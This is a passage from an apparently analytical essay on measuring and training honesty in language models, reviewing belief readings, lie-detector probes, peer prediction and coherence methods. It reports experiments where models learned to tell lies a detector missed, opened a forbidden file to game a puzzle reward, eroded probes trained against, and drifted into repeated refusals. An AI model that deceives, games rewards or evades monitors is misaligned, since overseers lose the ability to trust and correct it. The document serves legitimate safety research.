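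The researchers found the opposite problem in MASK. In one example, the model plays a secret service agent who has to answer the president's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply included stage directions, such as "I snap to attention", as if it were writing a story. When the researchers asked the model who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI researcher or engineer. A character's lie in a story contradicts what the author believes, but it isn't an attempt to deceive the reader. Some statements that MASK counts as lies may be of this kind.

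According to Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, asking a model the same thing in several ways is often enough to establish what it believes in a given conversation. This may fail when the model is keeping up a lie, because its answers to the follow-up questions may be part of the lie. The grader then has to ask outside that conversation and assume that the belief carries over.

That assumption is especially doubtful for advice, because the same sentence can be both pressure and evidence. If the user writes "I can't stand another year here", the model has a reason to flatter them by recommending the start-up, but the sentence is also evidence that leaving would be good for them. A neutral question that omits the sentence leaves out a legitimate reason for the recommendation, so the grader may mistake a sincere change of mind for dishonesty. Including the sentence would make the question no longer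 neutral. I don't think rewording can fully solve this, since what the user wants is part of what makes a job right for them.

### What it takes to have a belief

These problems raise the question of what it means for a model to believe something. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had already asked what a representation inside a model must satisfy to count as a belief. On one view, an agent has a belief only if something in its internal structure stands for the proposition it believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda prefer the philosopher Daniel Dennett's looser view that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behavior by treating it as an agent with that belief.

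A good enough probe should be able to detect beliefs if they are internal representations, but if they are patterns in behavior, there may be no single thing in the activations for it to find. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda give the example of a chess program that often plays a tactic called a discovered attack. An opponent can learn to expect the tactic, but the program may have no component that represents it, because it chooses each move through a general search.

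Inferring a model's beliefs from its behavior is also difficult. We can often work out what an animal believes from what it does because we have a fair idea of what it wants, but with language models we are unsure about both. In an ordinary conversation a model only produces text, so when two of its statements conflict, there is no other action to show which one it believes. Agents that write code or use other tools give researchers more behavior to examine. A grader could try something similar with career advice by asking the model, in a separate task, to plan the user's finances for the next two years. If the model called the start-up a safe choice but its plan sets aside six months of income for a job search, that is some evidence that it doubts its advice.

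Several slightly different beliefs may predict a model's behavior equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which of them the model holds. This could matter a lot for a belief like "learning is worth more than the money", which can be read in more than one way, though it matters little for a belief about the capital of France.

### Validation where the answer was known

Cooney and colleagues point out that tests of lie detectors are circular. Researchers need examples in which a model believes the opposite of what it says, but showing this is itself a kind of lie detection. They can therefore test a detector only on lies that another method has already caught. The tests leave out lies that no method can catch, so the results may be too optimistic.

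In practice, researchers have escaped this circle by choosing cases where they already knew the answer:

| Reading | Subject matter | Evidence of what the model believed |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral questions | Public facts | Consistent answers without pressure |
| Knowledge check | Written policies and customer records | A correct answer before the conversation |
| Detectors, prompted lies | Trivia | A correct answer under a neutral prompt |
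| Detectors, trained lies | Hidden behaviors and assumptions | The training itself, the written reasoning and, for some models, behavior on new tasks |
| Self-reports after a conversation | Proposals with reference documents | The model's own admission |
| Reported probability | Scenarios with reference answers | A monitor's reading of the answer and the reasoning |

When a model answers a trivia question correctly, we can reasonably infer that it believes the answer, because it would be unlikely to get it right by accident. This inference doesn't work for advice. If the model tells a neutral questioner that the user should stay at the insurance company, nobody can verify that the answer is correct, so nobody can use its correctness as evidence that the model believes it.

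The trained models are a partial exception, because the researchers had put the belief there themselves and nobody had to know whether a user was really a woman. Researchers could test readings on something closer to advice in the same way, by training a model on invented documents that portray a certain start-up as doomed, rewarding it for recruiting employees, and checking whether a reading still detects its low estimate of the start-up's chances. But Smith, Chughtai and Nanda note that training on such documents sometimes fails to implant the intended belief, especially when the belief is implausible. Researchers would need a belief reading to find out whether the training had worked.

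Testing a reading method on questions with known answers can also fail to show whether it detects what the model believes or only what the questioner would mark as correct. On trivia questions the two usually coincide, so a method that detects either one would do equally well. They can differ when a user asks about leaving a job for a start-up. The model may expect the start-up to fail while predicting that most people would approve of encouraging the user, and a method validated on trivia could return either view.

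## What happens when a model is trained against a reading of its beliefs

If a developer puts a working belief reading into the reward, the penalty becomes the gap between that reading and the listener's final belief, and training can change either one. As Friedl and colleagues point out, developers may have no direct access to a model's beliefs, so a training objective can depend only on a reading of them.

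Take the model that sells shares it gives a 0.3 chance of paying off. The developer reads this belief by asking a neutral question in a separate conversation. The pitch leaves the customer at 0.7, so the gap is 0.4. If the model tells the customer what it really thinks, the customer ends at 0.3 and the gap disappears. The gap also disappears if the model keeps its pitch and answers the neutral question with 0.7. If only the gap counts, honesty and the changed answer score equally well. But suppose that a sale pays 1, and that the customer buys whenever their final probability is above 0.5:

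| What the model does | Belief reading | Customer ends at | Gap | Sale | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleads the customer | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Tells the customer what it thinks | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misleads the customer and changes its neutral answer | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A heavier penalty solves only part of the problem. If the developer multiplies the gap by six, the penalty for a misleading pitch exceeds the reward for winning the sale, as long as the reading stays at 0.3. The last row still gets a reward of 1 because its gap is zero.

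How strongly training pushes toward the last row depends on where the reading comes from. GRPO reinforces the words of the answers it scores. If the developer asks the neutral question in a separate conversation and doesn't train on the answer, that answer changes only as a side effect of training on the pitch. This may still matter, since the same parameters produce the pitch and the answer. If the model states its belief in the same transcript as the pitch, training directly reinforces whatever statement closes the gap.

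*Self-CTRL* (2026), a method for making models' explanations agree with their behavior, deliberately uses this choice. Training the explanations makes the rules a model states better predictors of what it does, while training the behavior makes the model follow the rules it states. Both improve consistency, but improving honesty requires changing the pitch.

### Vague answers and convenient beliefs

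A model can also avoid the penalty by giving the grader nothing to compare. The MASK benchmark doesn't count a hedge as a lie, so a seller that says only that "many investors are excited" can't contradict its neutral answers. A reward that scores the customer's final belief handles this better, because a customer who starts at 0.55 and hears nothing definite is still 0.25 away from the model's belief. The grader may also record no belief if the model, when asked neutrally, says that nobody can predict share prices or gives a different number each time.

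The model may also come to believe the claims it makes to persuade others. Training can change how models treat a claim. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers put a false fact in a marked part of the prompt and used GRPO to reward the model for acting as if it were true, without ever citing the prompt as the source. The paper also reports that belief in facts outside the training set rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of different facts in the set doubled. This is only partial evidence of sincere belief, because a model that had learned to hide where it got a fact would earn the same reward.

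Training can affect beliefs that the training text never states. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) compares models trained on reactions that reflect a certain belief with models given neutral training. Even neutral training made the three models tested more likely to choose the belief that they were worthy, by 14 to 24 percentage points. A developer who sees a belief reading change after sales training can't assume that the sales reward caused the change.

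Training can also change what a model says more than it changes the model's internal representation of the truth. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small Qwen model to decide whether a goal follows from a set of facts and rules. They rewarded the model for answering "derivable" even without a valid proof, but rewarded "underivable" only if the model also gave a certificate that a checker accepted. If both rewards are 1 and the model's certificates pass 77 percent of the time, an honest "underivable" earns 0.77 on average, while a false "derivable" always earns 1. Under rewards like this, the model came to call most underivable goals derivable.

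Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a probe to the model's activations before this training. In the ten models that collapsed into bluffing, the probe still scored a derivable problem higher than an underivable one 92 to 99 percent of the time. But at its original cutoff, it classed 55 to 98 percent of the underivable problems as derivable, consistent with the models' false answers.

They conclude that the models were bluffing, because the scores still separated true from false. For an own-belief reward, the shift in the scores matters at least as much. The reward depends on whether the model's belief is 0.3 or 0.7, so a probe that kept the order but drifted upward would shrink the measured gap while the model went on misleading people. The scores drifted even though the probe was not part of the reward. Choosing a new cutoff would correct the drift, but that requires problems with known answers.

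### Cundy and Gleave's experiment

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested what happens when a lie detector helps decide which answers training rewards. They imagined a company with cheap raters, who prefer a deceptive answer unless someone alerts them to the deception, and expensive raters, who recognize it. The detector flags suspicious answers for the expensive raters to review.

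Their dataset has about 65,000 examples. Each contains several facts, a user's question about one or more of them, a truthful answer, and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently, and the deceptive answer is that nothing has.

Cundy and Gleave fitted the detector, a probe on a model's activations, using 5 percent of the examples and their correct labels. For the remaining examples, they simulated raters who valued a lie the detector missed at 2, a truthful answer at 1, and a lie the detector caught at −1. They turned these values into preferences between pairs of answers, so that a rater would choose a missed lie over the truth about 73 percent of the time. (They report that a rater would choose a caught lie over the truth about 5 percent of the time, but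 their formula gives 12.) Most of the experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these preferences, using either GRPO or DPO.

If the detector catches a share $d$ of lies, a lie picked at random is worth

$$2(1-d)-d=2-3d$$

This is less than 1, the value of the truth, whenever $d$ is above one third. A model that couldn't tell which lies would pass should therefore do better by being honest, even with a fairly poor detector. GRPO nevertheless produced overwhelmingly deceptive models when the detector caught less than about 70 percent of lies, with deception rates of over 85 percent. The models had learned to tell lies that the detector missed. With DPO, the rate stayed under 25 percent at realistic detection rates. Three of the trained models show the range:

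| Training method | Lies caught by the detector | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Cundy and Gleave found that the outcome depended on the detector's accuracy, the amount of exploration during training, and the strength of the KL penalty. Exploration explains the difference between the two methods. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, whereas GRPO has the model write its own and reinforces the ones that score well, so the model can discover which lies the detector misses. When the detector caught about 70 percent of lies, a strong KL penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one left about 90 percent of answers deceptive. The penalty made much less difference when the detector caught about 90 percent of lies.

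When Cundy and Gleave used a more powerful reward model with GRPO, the trained models generally became more deceptive at the same detection rate, presumably because the reward model predicted more accurately which lies would go unnoticed. They found no clear trend with model size, but all the models they compared were small.

In this experiment, an answer counted as deceptive only if it directly contradicted the facts in the prompt. The truth was therefore always known, which made it possible to label the 5 percent and measure the detection rate. For advice, a developer would have to fit the detector to lies about checkable facts and hope that it also caught insincere recommendations. Nobody could measure how often it did, so the developer might be training at a detection rate of 95 percent or 57 percent without knowing which.

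### Readings from an earlier copy

One way to stop a model from changing the reading is to take the reading from a frozen copy, whose parameters no longer change. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Features as Rewards* to reduce false claims in long factual answers. They fitted probes to the activations of Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to estimate whether a claim was false and whether a later correction had dealt with it. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model to retract or correct suspect claims. The main part of the reward came from probes on the frozen original.

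The full system made 58 percent fewer false claims than the original model. Most of the reduction came from finding doubtful claims while the model was answering and inserting retractions or corrections, each chosen as the best of 32 attempts. Changes in the trained model's own answers accounted for only 10 percentage points. Its answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, against 63.6 before training, so it had not simply become less specific. Prasad and colleagues found no sign that the model had learned to fool the probes, but say that this could change with more optimization.

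Although Prasad and colleagues describe their probes as reading the model's beliefs, they fitted them to verdicts from another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had looked the claims up on the web. The result is good evidence that a reward based on internal readings can work when a grader can find the truth for some of the training data. A grader couldn't look up a claim like "you'd learn far more at the start-up", so there would be no such verdicts for fitting a probe to claims of that kind.

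A frozen copy also goes out of date. Suppose the copy gives the shares a 0.3 chance of paying off, and further training on recent company reports has raised the speaker's own estimate to 0.6. An honest pitch leaves the customer with an estimate of 0.6 and incurs a penalty of 0.3. Repeating the outdated estimate incurs no penalty, so the reward now favors dishonesty. The developer can show the copy any documents in the speaker's prompt, but that doesn't transfer knowledge from the speaker's parameters. Replacing the copy regularly would keep it up to date, but would also bring in any convenient beliefs the speaker had picked up in the meantime.

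*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a method that uses a written answer as the reference. The model first answers a plain question with a short instruction to be honest. Training then makes that answer more likely when the same question comes with pressure, such as an incentive or an emotional appeal. The model can't improve its score by changing the plain answer, because that text is already fixed. This seems well suited to science questions, which are one source of the method's training data. But when a user says they can't stand another year in their job, that is relevant to the answer, and the method could teach the model to ignore it.

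### Keeping the reading out of the gradient

When the reading comes from a probe, training can use the probe's score in two ways. It can score finished answers and make the high-scoring ones more likely. It can also compute how each parameter affects the score through the activations, and adjust the parameters to improve the score directly. Researchers call this second method letting the gradient flow through the probe, and it changes how the model represents the answer as well as which answers it gives.

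In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a number puzzle with and without a probe's score in the reward. The model could solve the puzzle properly or look up the target in a file that the researchers had told it not to open. With ordinary GRPO, it learned within ten updates to open the file every time. Subtracting the probe's score from the reward stopped the model from opening the file in nearly all cases in every version, and honest solutions rose to between 96 and 98 percent.

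The probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 before training to 0.57, not much better than guessing, in the version where the gradient flowed through the score. When the score was used only as a number, accuracy fell only to between 0.87 and 0.90, whether the score came from the model in training or from a frozen one. A newly fitted probe reached at least 0.97 in every version, so the information was still in the activations.

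Fel and colleagues found a different problem in longer runs on harmful requests, where a score from a frozen copy supplied the whole reward. The probe remained fairly reliable, but the answers turned into long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which scored low on harmfulness. An adviser trained this way might likewise settle on warnings that apply to any decision, so keeping the probe accurate doesn't ensure good advice.

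Blocking gradients through the probe may not always keep it reliable. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that an ordinary reward penalty can shift a model's internal representations too. They also found that monitors with random errors worked as well as or better than monitors that were equally or more accurate but had systematic errors.

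*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) reports training Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against probes for dishonesty, letting the gradient flow through the probes and repeatedly refitting them as the model changed. The model's honesty on 100 MASK prompts rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with several, with no loss on general benchmarks. In parallel experiments on harmful requests, fixed probes failed because the model satisfied them completely while still complying with many of the requests.

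MASK compares a model's answers under pressure with its neutral answers, so a change in either could raise measured honesty. In the three examples the paper prints, the rise came from the answers under pressure. When asked plainly, the model said both before and after training that *Tyrannosaurus rex* was real, but only the trained model still said so when a user demanded an article proving the opposite. The trained model's reply to that demand also quotes a "Harvard paleontologist" in support, and MASK doesn't check whether the quotation is genuine.

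New probes could still detect dishonesty after this training, ranking a dishonest answer above an honest one 98 to 99 percent of the time. Libon and colleagues therefore conclude that the model can still be monitored. This is compatible with the failure that Fel and colleagues saw, which involved an old probe. But researchers need fresh examples of honest and dishonest answers to fit a new probe. Libon and colleagues used a dataset in which models were told to deceive, and no comparable dataset exists for insincere advice that a model gives without being told to.

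It is unclear how often a probe would need refitting. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) measured how much GRPO changed the directions in a model's activations that separate reasoning from memorization. The directions before and after training had an average cosine similarity of about 0.45, where 1 would mean no change and 0 no relation. But *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found only a small, gradual change, mostly in about ten features and in the later layers. A probe can also keep working after a direction changes. In one of Fel and colleagues' runs, the direction for harmfulness turned by about 50 degrees and the original probe worked almost as well as before.

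### KL penalties and readings kept for evaluation

A strong KL penalty helped Cundy and Gleave because their reference model was already fairly honest. If the reference model flatters users who want to leave their jobs, the penalty preserves the flattery. It also makes the model slower to learn everything else training is meant to teach. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such strong penalties are practical for the largest models, whose developers have been using weaker and weaker penalties.

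The developer could also apply a KL penalty to the answers to neutral questions, to keep the model from changing them to match its pitch. This would address the last row of the sales table more directly than a penalty on the pitch. But like using a frozen copy, it would also discourage the model from changing an answer for good reasons.

The most cautious option is to use belief readings only for evaluation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz has called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", because it may teach models to evade the tools developers need to check them. Libon and colleagues consider their results evidence against a categorical ban. In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals*, Neel Nanda (2026) says he doesn't know whether using internal readings to train frontier models would do more good than harm, but thinks it would be a mistake not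 to find out. He also sees no imminent risk or benefit, because such methods would be very awkward to fit into how companies now train those models.

Using a reading only for evaluation can still select for errors in it. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that looks most honest, that version may look better partly because of an error in the reading. But choosing among ten finished models is much weaker optimization than thousands of training updates. The larger drawback of using the reading only for evaluation is that the developer gives up the own-belief reward, which can't be computed during training without a reading.

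A developer can also train on one reading and keep another for evaluation. Cundy and Gleave recommend this kind of separate check. It works only if the two readings make different mistakes, and two probes fitted to the same trivia questions may well miss the same lies.

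## Scoring answers by agreement and consistency instead of truth

Several methods score an answer by how well it fits with other answers, either from other respondents or from the same model. This requires neither an answer key nor a measurement of what the model believes. Honest answers should tend to fit together because they all depend on the same world. But agreement is weak evidence of honesty, since two probes that miss the same lies will also agree with each other.

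### The Bayesian truth serum

Survey researchers faced this problem long before language models, because they couldn't check people's answers about private opinions or past behavior. Paying people for the most popular answer gives anyone who suspects they are in the minority a reason to lie. In 2004, Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which instead rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted.

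Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and also estimates what percentage of people will choose each answer. As Weaver and Prelec (2013) explain in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, the score for choosing answer $k$ is

$$\log\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}$$

Here $\bar x_k$ is the share of respondents who chose $k$, and $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted. (The full version also pays respondents for accurate predictions.)

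One of Weaver and Prelec's examples asks whether people have ever exaggerated the deductions on their tax returns. Suppose people who have exaggerated predict that 40 percent will say yes, and people who haven't predict 20 percent. Someone who has exaggerated then expects the average prediction to be only about 26 percent, because most people will predict 20 percent. This person expects "yes" to score about 0.42 and "no" about −0.17, so the honest answer is the better one even though they expect to be in the minority.

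This works because people treat their own case as evidence about others. In a well-known experiment, students who were willing to walk around campus wearing a "Repent" sign gave higher estimates of how many other students would do it. The proof that honest answers score best needs stronger assumptions. All respondents must start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed (a common prior), and each must update those beliefs on their own opinion by Bayes' rule. The sample must also be large, and each respondent must expect the others to answer honestly. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real surveys meet these conditions. For example, people with the same opinion should make identical predictions, but their predictions vary considerably.

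The researchers tested the method anyway, by asking 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognized, including 24 that the researchers had invented. Respondents who could win $25 for a high truth serum score claimed to recognize fewer invented items than a control group, but about as many real ones. This was true even when they also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognize. The researchers had told them that the scoring rewarded honesty, which may account for some of the effect. But in another experiment, people who received the payments without any explanation also claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on.

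The serum can work on people who don't fit its assumptions. The researchers could tell it worked only because they had asked about things that don't exist, so any claim to have heard of them had to be false.

### Peer prediction with language models

The truth serum asks every respondent to predict the others. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, give that job to a separate language model. Several models, called participants, answer the same question independently. Each takes turns as the source, whose answer is being scored, and as the target, whose answer the separate model has to predict. That model is called the expert, although it can be much weaker than the participants. It estimates the probability of the target's answer $A_t$ with and without seeing the source's answer $A_s$, and the source earns

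$$\log P(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P(A_t)$$

averaged over all targets and experts. A positive score means that the source's answer made the target's answer easier to predict.

Suppose a start-up is equally likely to survive or fail, and each participant has private information that points to the right outcome 80 percent of the time. Two honest participants agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Before seeing the source's answer, an expert who knows this gives each of the target's two possible answers a probability of 0.5. After seeing it, the expert gives a probability of 0.68 that the target's answer matches and 0.32 that it differs. The source therefore scores log(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for a match and log(0.32/0.5) = −0.45 nats for a mismatch.

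| What participants do | Chance of a match | Source's average score |
|---|---|---|
| All answer honestly | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| The source always says "survive", the others are honest | 0.50 | −0.07 |
| The source says the opposite of what it believes, the others are honest | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| All say the opposite of what they believe | 0.68 | 0.07 |

A participant who lies alone scores lower, and so does one who gives the same positive answer about every company. But if everyone lies in the same way, their answers match as often as if everyone were honest, so their scores don't fall. When half of the other participants lie, honest and dishonest answers each match half the time, and when more than half lie, lying scores higher.

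### What the theorems guarantee

Qiu, Carroll and Allen prove two theorems about this score. One adapts an earlier result and assumes that all participants and experts share the same prior over what each participant privately thinks. Under this assumption, honest answers from the participants and honest probabilities from the experts form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by changing only their own behavior, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score.

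The proof uses the fact that an honest source's average score equals the mutual information between its answer and the target's, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. Distorting an answer can't add information about the target's, so lying can't beat honesty on average. But distortion may not remove information either, so lying can tie with honesty, as it does in the last row of the table.

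The other theorem, which is new, lets participants and experts have different priors if these come independently from the same population. It assumes two limits. $I_0$ caps how strongly one participant's answer can bear on another's, and $L_0$ caps how far two priors can disagree about the probability of an answer, both measured in logarithms. With probability $1-\delta$, nobody can then gain more than $\epsilon$ by abandoning honesty, as long as the numbers of participants $n$ and experts $m$ satisfy

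$$\min(m,n)\ \ge\ \frac{16\,C}{\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{C}{\epsilon}+\frac{a}{\delta}\right)$$

where $C$ is the sum of $I_0$ and $L_0$, and $a$ is the number of possible answers. In the start-up example there are two answers and $I_0$ is 0.45. If priors differ by at most a factor of two, $L_0$ is 0.69. Limiting the gain from lying to 0.05 nats with 95 percent probability then takes about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. (The proof refers to this condition with $\epsilon$ squared, which would take many more.) The main training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the theorem offers no guarantee for it.

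For advice, the more troubling assumption is that a participant's report can depend only on its own private answer. A model that reads a user's message also gets information that helps it predict other models' answers. Suppose it expects the start-up to fail but is 90 percent sure that the target will recommend joining it. If the expert still considers both answers equally likely beforehand, the model scores 0.23 on average for recommending the start-up and −0.37 for honestly advising against it.

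A whole population can drift the same way. Suppose half of all users sound keen to leave their jobs, and every participant can tell which ones do but the expert can't. If all participants recommend leaving exactly when the user sounds keen, their answers always match. Once the expert has learned to expect matches, each source earns log 2 = 0.69 nats, ten times the reward for honesty in the table. A more perceptive expert would notice the keenness too and predict the target's answer without help, leaving the source with no reward, but the experiments favored weak experts.

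### Experiments with the answers withheld

Qiu, Carroll and Allen combined several benchmarks into a set of 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law. All the questions had known answers, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy, not for scoring or training.

In one experiment, researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. To restore that accuracy, they collected answers from four copies of the ordinary Llama model, one of them instructed to deceive, and scored the answers by peer prediction. The expert was SmolLM, which has only 135 million parameters. DPO training on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers then recovered most of the lost accuracy, and worked better than training on the verdicts of an LLM judge with 7 billion parameters.

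This is a striking result for such a small expert, but the training conditions were favorable. Three of the four participants were honest, and the model could answer many of the questions correctly before the researchers trained it to deceive.

In separate tests, Qiu, Carroll and Allen measured how well scores distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones. LLM judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. The researchers explain this by comparing the expert to a juror and the participants to informants. A lying informant does little damage to a juror who can solve the case alone, but a weak juror depends on the informant, so a lie ruins the juror's prediction and earns the informant a very low score.

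The pattern has exceptions. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model served as the expert for a 7-billion-parameter one, the honest version outscored the deceptive version on only 44 percent of questions. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and a much smaller participant, the figure was 81 percent. The researchers recommend trying several experts on a small set of tasks with known answers and keeping the best one, but this can't be done for career advice, which has no known answers.

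They also tested whether the method just rewards answers that resemble the majority's. It still worked better with weaker experts when participants came from different model families, when honest and deceptive models were equal in number, and when a model had learned to mislead people through ordinary RLHF. However, when at least two of four participants deceived, a 7-billion-parameter expert gave the deceptive participants higher scores, as expected from the start-up example. A 360-million-parameter expert did better, though its results were mixed when three of the four deceived.

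The results by subject are less encouraging for advice. The correlation between a domain's average peer prediction score and its average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy. The researchers suspect that models disagree less in their priors about science and mathematics. If so, the method works worst on questions for which an answer key is hardest to find.

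Part of the problem may be that the expert predicts the target's full text, typically 300 to 1,000 words, so a source can also earn reward by revealing how the target writes. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes a related measure that failed. It scored a response by how much it helped another model predict relevant search results, but the scores did not correlate with the ratings of the models that wrote the responses. The researchers suspected that accidental correlations between individual words had swamped the signal.

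### Internal coherence maximization

Peer prediction compares answers from different respondents. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) instead looks for consistency among a single model's judgments. Its method, internal coherence maximization, starts with a set of unlabeled claims, such as proposed answers to trivia questions, and searches for the true-or-false labels that a pretrained model judges most consistent with one another. It then trains the model on those labels.

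The search tries to maximize

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i))-\mathcal I(D)$$

The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how confidently the model can guess each label $y_i$ for a claim $x_i$ from all the other labeled claims in $D$. $\mathcal I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same math problem both labeled true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search can give every claim the same label, which is perfectly predictable but useless. This almost always happened when the task was to compare two replies.

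Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the search starts with about eight randomly labeled claims. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise $U$ and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, so that it doesn't get stuck on a poor set of labels. It can also relabel earlier claims, which limits the effect of early mistakes.

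| Task | Internal coherence | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct answers) |
| GSM8K (checking school mathematics) | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct answers) |
| Alpaca (which reply is more helpful and harmless) | 68.0% | 65.5% (human judgments) |

The figures are accuracies on test questions. Wen and colleagues were suspicious of such good results, so they repeated the experiment on a copy of the data with the labels removed. One author also reproduced the findings independently with different code.

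The method finds a concept the model already has, which may not be the one the developer wants. To show this, Wen and colleagues imagined a reader who prefers poems that mention the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem doesn't single out the sun. With advice, the method seems more likely to fail by finding a familiar concept that the developer doesn't want. People often like encouraging replies, so labels based on "what the user wants to hear" could be perfectly consistent with each other.

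Wen and colleagues also tested a task without known correct answers. They had the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of replies by which was more helpful, harmless and honest, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train an assistant. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. This task is closer to giving advice than any factual benchmark is. But the scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so we can't tell from them whether either assistant was telling users what it believed.

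### Why coherence can help

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that making a model's answers agree with one another can improve their accuracy because pretraining supplies the missing supervision. A pretrained model has learned a great deal about which answers occur together, and searching for coherent answers applies that knowledge to all the questions at once.

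They define the coherence of a set of answers as the sum of the log probabilities of each answer given the ones before it. If the order of the answers doesn't matter, this sum equals the log probability of the whole set. With base-2 logarithms, the negative of coherence is roughly the number of bits needed to encode the answers using the model's probabilities. A set of answers that follows from a few general principles takes fewer bits to encode than one full of exceptions.

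Preferring short descriptions is a standard way to stop a model from fitting the quirks of its training data, known as regularization. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues use it to bound the difference between a set's accuracy on $N$ randomly chosen labeled questions and its accuracy on all the questions. With probability $1-\delta$, the difference is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi+\log_2 e+\log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

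where $\chi$ is the coherence, which is never positive. Suppose a developer has 1,000 labeled questions and wants 95 percent confidence. If the answers take 100 bits to describe, their overall accuracy is within 32 percentage points of their accuracy on the labeled ones. If they take 1,000 bits, the bound exceeds 100 points and is worthless. For advice, $N$ is zero and there is no bound at all.

The researchers also prove that, in a certain worst case, the model that best approximates the source of the data gives the highest guaranteed accuracy, which is a reason to use a pretrained model. They caution that this doesn't make coherence the best form of regularization in practice. They conjecture that maximizing coherence can work without labels because the pretrained model already encodes enough correct examples to take their place.

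That is plausible for school mathematics. In one of their experiments, a 1-billion-parameter Llama repeatedly answered 100 such problems, using its own answers to other problems as examples. Its average accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 percent over 40 rounds. The best accuracy in each run averaged 45.9 percent, but different runs reached their best at widely different points. Stopping at the right point therefore matters, but finding it requires the correct answers or some other measure of quality.

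In another experiment, closer to the problem of dishonesty, the researchers had GPT-5 write both honest solutions to hard mathematical problems and wrong but convincing ones. A model with 0.6 billion parameters assigned the deceptive solutions higher probability when it scored each solution separately. But honest solutions to related problems helped to predict one another more than deceptive ones did. Someone who lies about one theorem has to avoid many true statements about related theorems, and this leaves a detectable pattern even when the judge can't follow the mathematics.

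Advice has fewer related claims that could contradict it. A model can tell every user to follow their dreams without contradicting anything it tells the next user, and "always encourage" is about as short as a description of a policy can be. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues argue that pretraining data rules out most coherent falsehoods. It probably does rule out conspiracy theories, but it seems much less likely to rule out a slightly over-optimistic view of start-ups, which is common in human writing.

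The choice of scoring model also matters. As pretrained models grew larger, their coherence scores tracked the quality of other models' answers more closely. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* reports a similar comparison for chat models trained on human preferences, whose scores tracked quality less closely as the models grew. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues say they measured agreement between coherence and truthfulness, but both comparisons judged quality by ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the answer they prefer. The finding is a reason to score answers with a pretrained model rather than the assistant that users talk to, but it is weak evidence about truth.

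### Belief changes that nobody should be able to predict

A further test looks at how beliefs change. If you expect to be more confident tomorrow that a start-up will survive, you should already be more confident today. For a rational reasoner, evidence can move a belief in either direction, but the expected change is zero:

$$\mathbb E[\Delta b\mid b_{\text{prior}}=p]=0\quad\text{for every }p$$

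This is the martingale property. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used it to test whether reasoning moves language models further toward the views they already favored. As a model reasoned, an LLM judge rated how strongly its text supported a claim, from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted the line $\Delta b=\beta_1 b_{\text{prior}}+\beta_0$, where $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the earlier rating and $\Delta b$ is the change from it. They call the slope $\beta_1$ the Martingale Score. A positive score means that a model moves further toward a claim the more it favored the claim to begin with.

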